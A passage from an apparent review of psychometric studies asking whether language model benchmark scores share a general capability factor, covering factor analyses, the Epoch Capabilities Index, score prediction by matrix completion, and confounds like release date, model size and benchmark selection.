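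Burnell and colleagues' results are compatible with a strong general factor, although they concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". With 27 tests, an average correlation of 0.56 means that the first principal component explains at least 58% of the variance. The three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, as we would expect if a more general factor influenced all three.

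The sample of 29 models was very small for 27 tests, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. The reasoning factor depended heavily on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored 3.1 and 3.6, while no other model scored above 1.04. A second, Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, sorted the tests into nearly the same three groups, but it used the same 29 models.

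Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models, twenty times as many, and found a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models, and removed near-copies. Larger samples with looser rules about copies gave very similar results. Their final statistical model has a general factor behind all twelve tests, a weaker factor shared by the reading and knowledge tests, and a few extra links between very similar tests. They had expected four groups of abilities under a general factor, but that version produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but that reproduced the correlations badly.

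This is more than the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give for people. They suggest that one reason is reliability. Many of the model tests have hundreds or thousands of questions, and a computer doesn't get tired or distracted, so the scores contain little of the random error that weakens correlations. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.75, the measured correlation will be 0.73 when the tests have a reliability of 0.97 (the median in this study), but only 0.59 when they have a reliability of 0.78, which is realistic for people. Reliability can't explain the whole gap, since even the shorter model tests correlated at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests.

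The tests were also quite alike. Nine of the twelve came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. But tests on similar subjects did not always correlate highly. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, while European history and health science correlated at 0.94.

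Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to become chatbots. On eight benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The second component put most weight on mathematics and programming, and the third mainly on programming. They wanted to use the components to forecast results on harder tasks, and had some success. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

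Ruan and colleagues did not standardise the scores before calculating their 80% figure, so benchmarks with widely spread scores counted for more. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 27% to 89%, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, ranged only from 32% to 60%. TruthfulQA also fits the general pattern worst. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters scored 47.5% on it, while Llama 2, with 70 billion, scored 44.9%. If every benchmark had counted equally, the first component would probably have explained less of the difference between models.

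### Recent models

The largest recent factor analysis is a small part of *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which is mainly about giving language models tests that psychologists use on patients. To find out what ordinary benchmarks measure, the researchers also took the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

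The study used principal axis factoring, a common form of factor analysis. Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on this factor, so even the two with the lowest loadings should correlate at about 0.58 or more.

This is the most useful of the factor analyses described here for current models, because it has a fairly large sample, uses a sensible rule for keeping factors, and reports a share of total variance. Its weakness is that Haznitrama and colleagues only used benchmarks with results for more than 100 models, and developers are likely to all try to do well on benchmarks that are so widely used.

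Epoch AI looked at pairs of benchmarks instead and did not fit any factors. It calculated rank correlations and used only benchmarks that all had at least five models in common with one another. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and once swaps the last two medians.)

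These correlations can be converted into how often two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order. Unrelated benchmarks would do so half of the time. If scores are roughly normally distributed, benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.68 do so about 75% of the time, and those with a correlation of 0.79 about 80% of the time. So a second mathematics test is a slightly better guide to a model's mathematical rank than a programming test is, but most of the agreement does not depend on the tests sharing a subject.

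Individual correlations can be very unreliable with so few models. If two unrelated benchmarks have only five models in common, their rank correlation will be 0.7 or higher by chance about 12% of the time. The median over a hundred or more pairs is much steadier, but it still depends on which models people chose to test and how far apart they were released.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The high correlations are Epoch AI's reason for summarising each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which adds a slope to the simple curve of ability minus difficulty. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

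score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, they should score 40% and 66%. With a slope of 3, they should score 23% and 88%. A steep benchmark separates these two models well, but soon becomes useless as models improve.

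Nobody can measure C, D or α directly, so a program estimates them all at once. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and calculates the score each model would get on each benchmark with those values. It then adjusts the values to minimize the squared differences between the calculated and real scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

The scale's unit is arbitrary, like its zero point, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes leaves every expected score unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model with an index of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete,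 measured by how long the tasks take a person.

The method assumes a single capability. On average, its curves explained 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to these same scores, so the percentages would probably be somewhat lower for new results. The percentages are still close to the share of variance that factor analysis attributes to a single factor.

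Epoch AI also calculates indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Differences between these indices show a model's particular strengths, which can't be seen from the general index alone. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general index even if it is very capable in its field.

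### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If a few factors explain nearly all of the difference between models, we should be able to predict most of a model's scores from a handful of its scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this on a much wider range of benchmarks. In May 2026 they collected public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which covered only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They merged different versions of the same model or benchmark, since predicting one from the other would have been too easy, and dropped models and benchmarks with few results. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with results for 2,604 of the 11,172 pairs (23.3%).

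Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe this score matrix as "effectively rank-2". In a table of rank 1, each model has one number, each benchmark has one number, and every score is the product of the two. In a table of rank 2, each model and each benchmark has two numbers, and every score is the sum of two products. Real scores never fit exactly, so they hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest using different ranks. The error was smallest at rank 2. Higher ranks made the predictions worse, which usually means that the extra factors were fitting random variation in the known scores.

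Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at blocks of the table with no empty cells. In a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the first two for 98%. In the other blocks, the first two components accounted for a similar share, 91% to 96%, but these blocks are much weaker evidence because they contain few models. The largest by number of benchmarks covers 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two components would account for at least 40% of the variance whatever the scores were.

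Their prediction method, BenchPress, is a form of matrix completion, which streaming services have used to guess how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. It has four steps.

1. Convert each percentage score s to its logit, log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near the ends, where a few points can represent a large difference in ability. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.
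2. Standardise each benchmark's known scores.
3. Find the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, and use them to fill the empty cells.
4. Undo the first two steps to turn the predictions back into ordinary scores.

The third step does most of the work. Because each benchmark now has an average of 0, the formula for a predicted score x is short:

x = a + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

Here a is the average of the model's known standardised scores, u₁ and u₂ are two numbers for the model, and v₁ and v₂ are two numbers for the benchmark. The program estimates the u's and v's from the known scores. It starts with random v's and calculates the u's that fit those scores best. It then holds the u's fixed, recalculates the v's, and keeps alternating until the values barely change. A penalty on large values keeps a few scores from having too much influence on the fit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeat the process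 from several random starting points and average the results.

Suppose a model's known scores average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and its other two numbers are 0.5 and −0.4. If the benchmark's numbers are 0.2 and 0.75, the two products add up to −0.2, so the predicted score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the benchmark's mean. If the benchmark has a mean logit of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, the prediction is a logit of 1.0, or 73%. The model's average alone would have given 77%. The two products lower the prediction because this model is slightly worse at this kind of test than its general level suggests.

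BenchPress therefore uses three numbers for each model: its average and two corrections. The evidence for rank 2 came from a simpler method with no separate average. Both methods are consistent with one dominant dimension and a small amount of further structure, but the exact number 2 shouldn't carry much weight.

### What an error of four or five points means

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, so if BenchPress predicts 70%, there is about an even chance that the real score lies between 65% and 75%.

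That is close to the accuracy of the scores themselves. Rerunning the same test can change a score by one to three points, and using different testing software can change it by more than five. Predicting a result from a model's other scores is therefore often about as informative as taking it from another laboratory's report. For comparison, GPT-5.5 predicted scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden, and 3.5 when it could see them and perhaps recall some of the results.

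Five points still matter when models are close. BenchPress put 84% of all pairs of models in the right order, and 92% of pairs whose real scores were at least five points apart. The number of pairs in each group implies that it ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, little better than chance, though this figure is rough because the published accuracies are medians across benchmarks. The significance of five points also depends on the starting score. A model that scores 55% instead of 50% makes a tenth fewer mistakes, but one that scores 99% instead of 94% makes five-sixths fewer.

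Some of the smaller errors reported in the paper are underestimates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that five well-chosen benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and a programming contest rating, are enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. But they chose the five using the same table they tested on, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. They also counted known scores this way in a more realistic test on 27 newly released models, where BenchPress could learn only from older models. The median error there was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Some of these models may have had only 21 scores, so with ten known, almost half of their errors would be zero by definition.

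Predicting a benchmark score without any other benchmarks from the same category, such as a mathematics score without other mathematics scores, made no detectable difference to the error across the 43 benchmarks tested. Removing benchmarks that correlated with the target at 0.85 or higher did make predictions worse. So the useful information about a benchmark often comes from tests in other fields, which fits the small gap Epoch AI found between correlations within and across categories.

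BenchPress is much less accurate for unusual models. Its typical error was about 40 times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest. Predictions were better when the table contained another model with a similar pattern of scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the method can't be relied on without one. A true specialist would have no similar model in the table, so we can learn little about specialists from BenchPress's accuracy.

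### Why researchers find one, two or three factors

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, Hull method | Three correlated factors, together 82% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor plus one narrower factor | General factor 66% of total variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components of unstandardised scores | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
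| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor, 75% of total variance |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair | 15 or 17 | Rank correlations | Median 0.73 |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | Curve with one capability per model | 71% of variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Matrix completion | Smallest error with two factors, median error 4.6 points |

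Later studies didn't find Burnell and colleagues' language modelling factor because they used different tests. Four of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks measured language modelling directly, either by how well a model predicted real text or by whether it preferred grammatical sentences. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be worse at this and better at reasoning, so the two skills formed separate factors. The later studies mostly used tests with right and wrong answers, such as exam questions and programming problems, and factor analysis can't find a factor for a skill without several tests of it.

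The choice of models matters just as much. Four of the 21 model families in Ruan and colleagues' sample were made for programming. One of these models, StarCoder, scored 34% on the programming test HumanEval and 32% on the general knowledge questions of MMLU. Llama 2 70B scored 30% on HumanEval and 70% on MMLU. Models like StarCoder help to create a separate programming component because they program better than their general knowledge scores would suggest. Without programming models in the sample, this third component would probably be weaker, even with the same eight tests.

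Rules for keeping factors also use different criteria. Parallel analysis keeps a factor if it is larger than chance would produce, while the Hull method keeps it if it improves the fit enough to justify including it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether a factor helps predict hidden scores. A factor can pass one test and fail another, as Ilić and Gignac found when parallel analysis indicated a single factor that didn't fit the data.

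The rules for choosing the number of factors can disagree. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested 83 models on eight tasks in Danish, and both parallel analysis and the older rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 gave one factor. The paper also analysed a public leaderboard with 2,859 models and six English tests. There the older rule again gave one factor, but parallel analysis gave two, although the second had only a 3% share. With thousands of models, chance produces almost no correlation, so parallel analysis can detect even a tiny second factor. The number of factors it finds may therefore grow with the sample while the general factor stays just as dominant.

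The same Danish results also include two very different percentages for the same scores. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance, but Holm and colleagues say in their summary that one factor explains 95%. The 75% is a share of the total variance, which includes differences due to random error and to skills that only one test measures. The 95% comes from a factor analysis and appears to be a share of the common variance, the part that the factors explain between them. In the detailed results, the first factor has 93% and the second 7%, which leaves nothing for error or for skills specific to one test. If an analysis keeps only one factor, that factor's share of the common variance is 100% by definition. A share of common variance therefore can't be compared with the usual 40 to 60% for human intelligence, which is a share of total variance.

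Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that Ilić and Gignac's general factor explained 85% of the variance, but it explained 66%. The 85% seems to come from an earlier paper that Ilić wrote alone, which Ruan and colleagues cite for a factor explaining 85% of performance on two other collections of tests. The 66% also depends on the method. The average correlation between the twelve tests was 0.73, so a principal component analysis of the same table would have given at least 75%. The general factor explains less because Ilić and Gignac's model assigns some of the overlap between tests to the reading and knowledge factor and to the extra links between similar tests.

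The factor and component analyses with more than 50 models give fairly similar results when all are expressed as shares of total variance: 66%, 75%, 75% and nearly 80%. Even if a general factor explains 75% of the variance, the remaining differences have half the standard deviation of the original scores. Tests in Ilić and Gignac's data had an average standard deviation of about 20 points, so a model's score on a particular test would typically be about 10 points above or below what its general level predicts.

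## How much of the correlation comes from release date, size and sampling

Most of the tables behind these estimates mix models of different ages and sizes. A large model from 2025 does better than a small model from 2020 at nearly everything, so two benchmarks could correlate even if their scores were unrelated among models of the same age and size. The general factor would then reflect little more than when developers released each model and how much they spent on it.

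### Holding the release date fixed

The partial correlation formula, which Spearman used to remove the effect of age, can test this. If two benchmarks correlate with each other at r, and each correlates with release date at s, the formula becomes

partial correlation = (r − s²) / (1 − s²).

Suppose the benchmarks correlate at 0.73 and s is 0.71. Then s² is 0.504, so release date accounts for about half of the variance on each benchmark and would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.50 between them. The formula gives a partial correlation of 0.226 / 0.496, or about 0.46. Date explains a good part of the correlation in this example, but it would need to correlate with both benchmarks at about 0.85 to explain all of it.

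The real trends are at least this strong. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time for his 19 models with complete scores. Date accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance, equivalent to correlations with date of 0.69 to 0.85. He then subtracted the lines, leaving how far each model scored above or below the trend for its date. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and it still passed parallel analysis. However, the 77% is a share of only the remaining variance, since subtracting the trends had removed about half to three-quarters of each benchmark's variance.

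Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test on much newer models, using twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026. Four are "economic" benchmarks, which test paid professional work or tasks that require tools, such as handling a bank customer's request. The other eight cover knowledge, science, programming, long documents and following instructions. Many models can run with more or less reasoning, and Zhu counted each setting as a separate configuration. The main analysis uses the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and parallel analysis kept one factor.

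Zhu extracted three factors anyway, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5%, and release date explained about half of the differences in models' scores on that factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the factor analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

Before collecting the data, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 percentage points. The actual fall was 14.9, so the prediction narrowly failed, but this tells us little. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Zhu also acknowledges having chosen the threshold after misreading an earlier result by Kearns. The size of the fall depends on which models are in the table and what the adjustment removes:

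| Models | Adjustment | Fall in first factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | Release date | 14.9 points |
| 89 base models, one configuration each | Release date | 24.1 points |
| 58 models with known training compute | Release date | 16.5 points |
| The same 58 models | Release date and training compute | 9.3 points |

Before any adjustment for release date, the first factor's share was 74.5% for the 96 configurations and 90.2% for the 89 base models. Leaving out seven near-duplicates therefore changed the share by more than removing the date trend did. The share is too unstable to give a precise estimate of how much release date contributes to the correlation.

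The fall was smaller after adjusting for both date and compute than after adjusting for date alone. This seems odd, since removing two influences should take out at least as much shared variation as removing one. Zhu's explanation is that date and compute overlap because later models are also larger. Another possibility is that compute also accounts for much of the second and third factors. Removing it would then shrink those factors too, which could leave the first with a larger share of what remained. A factor's share of common variance can stay the same when correlations fall sharply. If every correlation in a table fell from 0.8 to 0.2, one factor would still account for all the common variance.

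After Zhu adjusted for release date, parallel analysis still kept one factor, so removing the trend over time did not remove the general factor. Zhu also predicted scores on the economic benchmarks for models left out of the calculation. Release timing and scale predicted 46% of the variance, while the average of a model's scores on the other benchmarks predicted 77%. If the general factor reflected only age and size, the other scores should not have predicted much better than timing and scale did. But part of the gap may reflect missing information about scale, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models.

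Zhu mainly asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something separate. Under the rule Zhu chose in advance, they did not form their own factor. They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors, but two of the three pairs of factors correlated at about 0.7. Using three factors instead of the average score raised the predicted share of variance from 77% to 81%. This small gain appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The linear methods also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better with three factors, so the extra structure isn't specific to economic tasks.

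### Whether the general factor is weakening

Another way to limit the effect of date is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
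| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked when all the leading companies were taking the same approach, training larger models on more text, and then weakened as they began to specialise and to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The last period has too few models to show this. Its four models can differ in only three independent ways, so the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if the four tests were unrelated. The observed 64% is barely higher. Krakauer notes that parallel analysis can't be used on so few models, and he treats the apparent second factor as only suggestive.

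The two middle periods are more informative. Parallel analysis kept one factor in each, even though the models were released within about a year in the first period and six months in the second. This is good evidence that the general factor is more than a date trend. The fall from 92% to 80% is much less certain. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. An average of six correlations is less noisy, but all six come from the same seven models.

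Correlations can also fall without any change in how abilities relate to one another, because they depend on how much the models differ. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73, and a general factor accounts for 73% of the variance on each, with skills specific to that test accounting for the other 27%. If the next group of models has half the standard deviation on the general factor, the variance from that factor falls to a quarter, from 73 to about 18, while the test-specific variance stays at 27. The correlation becomes 18 / (18 + 27), or 0.40, close to the 0.43 that Krakauer found in the last period. By then the best models were close to the maximum score on several of these tests, which limits how much differences in general ability can affect their scores.

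Zhu's results are also evidence against a lasting decline. In 2026, with newer models and mostly harder tests, the first principal component accounted for 79% of total variance.

### How much the general factor depends on size

The sizes of freely downloadable models are public, unlike those of many companies' best models. Kearns studied 4,395 downloadable models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. He predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After he subtracted these predictions from the scores, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to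 49% of the total variance.

Kearns nevertheless calls the general factor illusory, because he thinks it is a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, his largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between language models on that factor. He then made two changes to the statistical model. He included size as an influence on the factors, and he assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. With these changes, the largest factor accounted for 41% of the common variance and the second for 36%.

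Size did not cause the change in those percentages, even though they seem to support his argument. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its two largest factors had 41% and 37%. The drop in the average correlation is better evidence about size, and it shows that size explains only part of the pattern. Parameter count is also a crude measure of scale, because two models with the same count may have trained on very different amounts of text. Adjusting for parameters alone could therefore leave some of the effect of scale in the scores.

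*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures for the scores on the same leaderboard. It used more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks.

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.090 | 0.95 |
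| One general factor | 0.059 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.054 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors, with no general factor | 0.054 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.043 | 0.77 |

The prediction score is the chance that a structure gives a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Separate factors predict answers well but can't explain why benchmarks correlate. The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers badly, which suggests it has fitted chance patterns. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, which psychologists call a bifactor model, because it does well on both measures.

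Hardy and colleagues have stronger evidence for the general factor than for the factors for individual benchmarks. The flexible structures still fitted fairly well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the leftover patterns only partly follow the benchmarks' subjects. The researchers also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has checked whether they do the same for language models.

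Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance in scores to model size, mostly through its effect on the general factor. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, by 0.52. It changed the other five benchmark-specific factors by at most 0.13. The factor for following instructions depended on how developers had fine-tuned a model and hardly at all on its size.

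### Thousands of models, far fewer independent cases

Another 9% of the variance depends on the contributor, mainly the account that uploaded the model. The underlying type of model accounts for 4%, and the way its makers tuned and packaged it for 2%. These percentages look small partly because 43% of the variance comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. Contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance. Hardy and colleagues don't conclude that some contributors are better at building models. Differences between accounts may come from things that the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data and computing budgets.

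Most contributors started with one of a small number of base models, then fine-tuned it, merged it with another, or compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. The resulting models inherit most of their abilities from the base model, so their scores are not independent evidence about how abilities correlate.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a leaderboard has 500 versions of each of two base models. If one base model happens to be better at both law and mathematics, scores in the two subjects will have a correlation of nearly 1 across the thousand models. If it is better at law but worse at mathematics, the correlation will be nearly −1. In both cases, the thousand scores in each subject provide only a single comparison between two base models.

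For the average score of a group, statisticians have a simple formula for the loss of information. If n models come in families of m, and two members of a family correlate at ρ, the equivalent number of independent models is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A hypothetical sample of 4,000 models made from 100 base models, with 40 versions of each and a ρ of 0.8, carries about as much information as 124 independent models. Correlations between benchmarks lose precision in a similar way, so a study that treats all 4,000 as independent will report far too narrow a margin of error. The most popular base models also dominate the results. Hardy and colleagues allow for contributors in their estimates of how size affects each factor, but not when they compare the six structures.

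Removing near-copies makes the models in a sample more independent, but not fully. Leading companies train on overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer points out, so even models with no common ancestor may share strengths and weaknesses. Still, near-copies probably don't create the general factor, since it remained when Ilić and Gignac removed them from their sample and when Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model.

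### Saturated tests, empty cells and the choice of benchmarks

When a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum, it no longer correlates reliably with other tests among those models. This can hide a general factor. Saturation can have the opposite effect in a table that covers many years. If half of the models are old and near the bottom of every test, and half are new and near the top, each benchmark mostly separates the two groups. All the correlations will then be high, which can exaggerate the general factor.

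Tests that are too hard cause similar problems. Most models in Zhu's data scored near zero on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, so a few strong models had a large influence on its correlations. When Zhu repeated the analysis, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 94.5% with ranks, and to 91.8% with a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale. The uneven spread of scores therefore does not explain the factor's large share, at least in this table.

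Filling in missing scores can also raise or lower correlations. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.50, but half of the models have taken only the first. If we predict their missing scores from the first test, the new points all lie on a line, and the correlation rises to 0.63. If we instead give each of these models the average score on the second test, it falls to 0.35. Methods that fill gaps using a few common factors, as BenchPress does, likewise make a table look simpler than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this problem by testing their predictions against real scores they had hidden.

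Krakauer and Zhu avoided it by analysing only models with complete scores, but those models are unusual too. Zhu used the 96 configurations that Artificial Analysis had tested on every benchmark, out of 421 with scores on most of them. People usually run the newest and most expensive tests on leading general-purpose models. A model that does only one thing well is unlikely to have a complete set of scores, so this selection removes the cases that would most weaken the correlations.

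People also choose which benchmarks to build and keep using. Researchers often judge a new test partly by whether models that seem better score higher on it. If a widely admired model does worse than a weak one, they may suspect a fault in the test, which favours benchmarks that agree with existing ones. Krakauer adds that benchmark designers know what current models can do, and that companies then train their models to do well on known benchmarks. This could raise scores on different benchmarks together, as in Burnham's contingent world.

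Adding several versions of one test also inflates the first component. If six tests all correlate at 0.30, the first component explains 42% of the variance. Adding five near-copies of one test, all correlated with it and each other at 0.95, raises that share to 58%, although the copies cover nothing new. Real collections have milder forms of this problem. All 19 of Kearns's tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, and Zhu's twelve benchmarks include two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The bias could run the other way if, as Burnham suspects, tests on which the top models do badly get more attention. Nobody has a list of all possible tasks from which to draw a fair sample, so no statistical correction can remove this uncertainty.

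### Whether to correct for scale at all

Defenders of a general ability can reasonably object that these corrections may remove a real shared cause. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age, but they do so through separate processes, so holding age fixed rightly removes the correlation. A larger training run, however, may improve one underlying ability that law and mathematics both use. If so, removing the effect of scale also removes the effect of that ability, and the corrected correlation understates how closely the skills depend on each other.

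Scale strongly affects scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Training compute accounted for about a third of the differences in their MMLU-Pro scores, and for 80 to 90% of performance among the very best models. Release date also partly reflects better methods. According to Mertens and colleagues, matching the scores of late 2024 with the methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. Zhu accepts that adjusting for date removes real progress.

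Even if law and mathematics drew on separate abilities, larger training runs would raise scores in both because they include more text about each. Correcting for model size or release date can't show whether scores rise together for this reason or because of a shared ability. To find out, researchers have to change what models train on and measure the effect on other subjects.

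## Where capabilities come apart

Benchmark tables show specialisation only where a model does better or worse at particular things than its overall level predicts. Among today's leading models, these differences are small between broad subjects. They are much larger between individual tasks, and when AI models are compared with people.

### Burnham's second component

For Epoch AI, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, he used its best score on each benchmark. He estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models, giving the closest models the most weight.

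The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. The twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. This share of the variance is lower than the 66 to 80% in the larger factor analyses, probably because Burnham's benchmarks were more varied and included video and computer use.

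Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance, and the rest looked like noise. Seven benchmarks make up over 80% of the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
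| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models that ranked highest on this component were all Claude models, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. A model's position therefore reflects its relative strengths and weaknesses but doesn't measure its overall capability.

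If you multiply the two components' weights for each benchmark, the products must add up to zero. Since the first component's weights are all positive, the second must have some negative ones, whatever the data. The minus signs therefore don't mean that Anthropic made its models worse at mathematics by training them as agents. Which benchmarks have the same sign is informative, and here the four agentic tests do.

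Burnham treats Claudiness as weak evidence and considers general capability plus noise a pretty good approximation. The match with Anthropic's priorities is less convincing than it looks, because a colleague recognised the pattern only after Burnham had seen the weights. His way of filling gaps may also have strengthened the pattern, since the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models.

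### A test on newer models

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models specialise, using individual questions and newer models. A router is a program that sends each question to one of several models, usually to save money. Choosing a model by subject is worthwhile only if the models have different strengths. The researchers gave 26 models 800 questions from 17 benchmarks (the paper lists 18), covering programming, general knowledge, mathematics, office work and other areas.

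They started with the Rasch model of ability θ minus difficulty b, and then added a term for specialisation:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b + p·f)).

Here p is a list of numbers describing the model's leanings, f is a matching list describing the question, and p·f is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If a model's programming leaning is 1 and a question's programming value is 0.5, the question is half a unit easier for that model, which raises a 50% chance of success to 62%.

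They compared the two versions by their negative log-likelihood. For each answer, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome, whether the answer was right or wrong. The error is the average over all answers. An outcome scores 0 if the formula gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 if 50%, and 4.6 if 1%.

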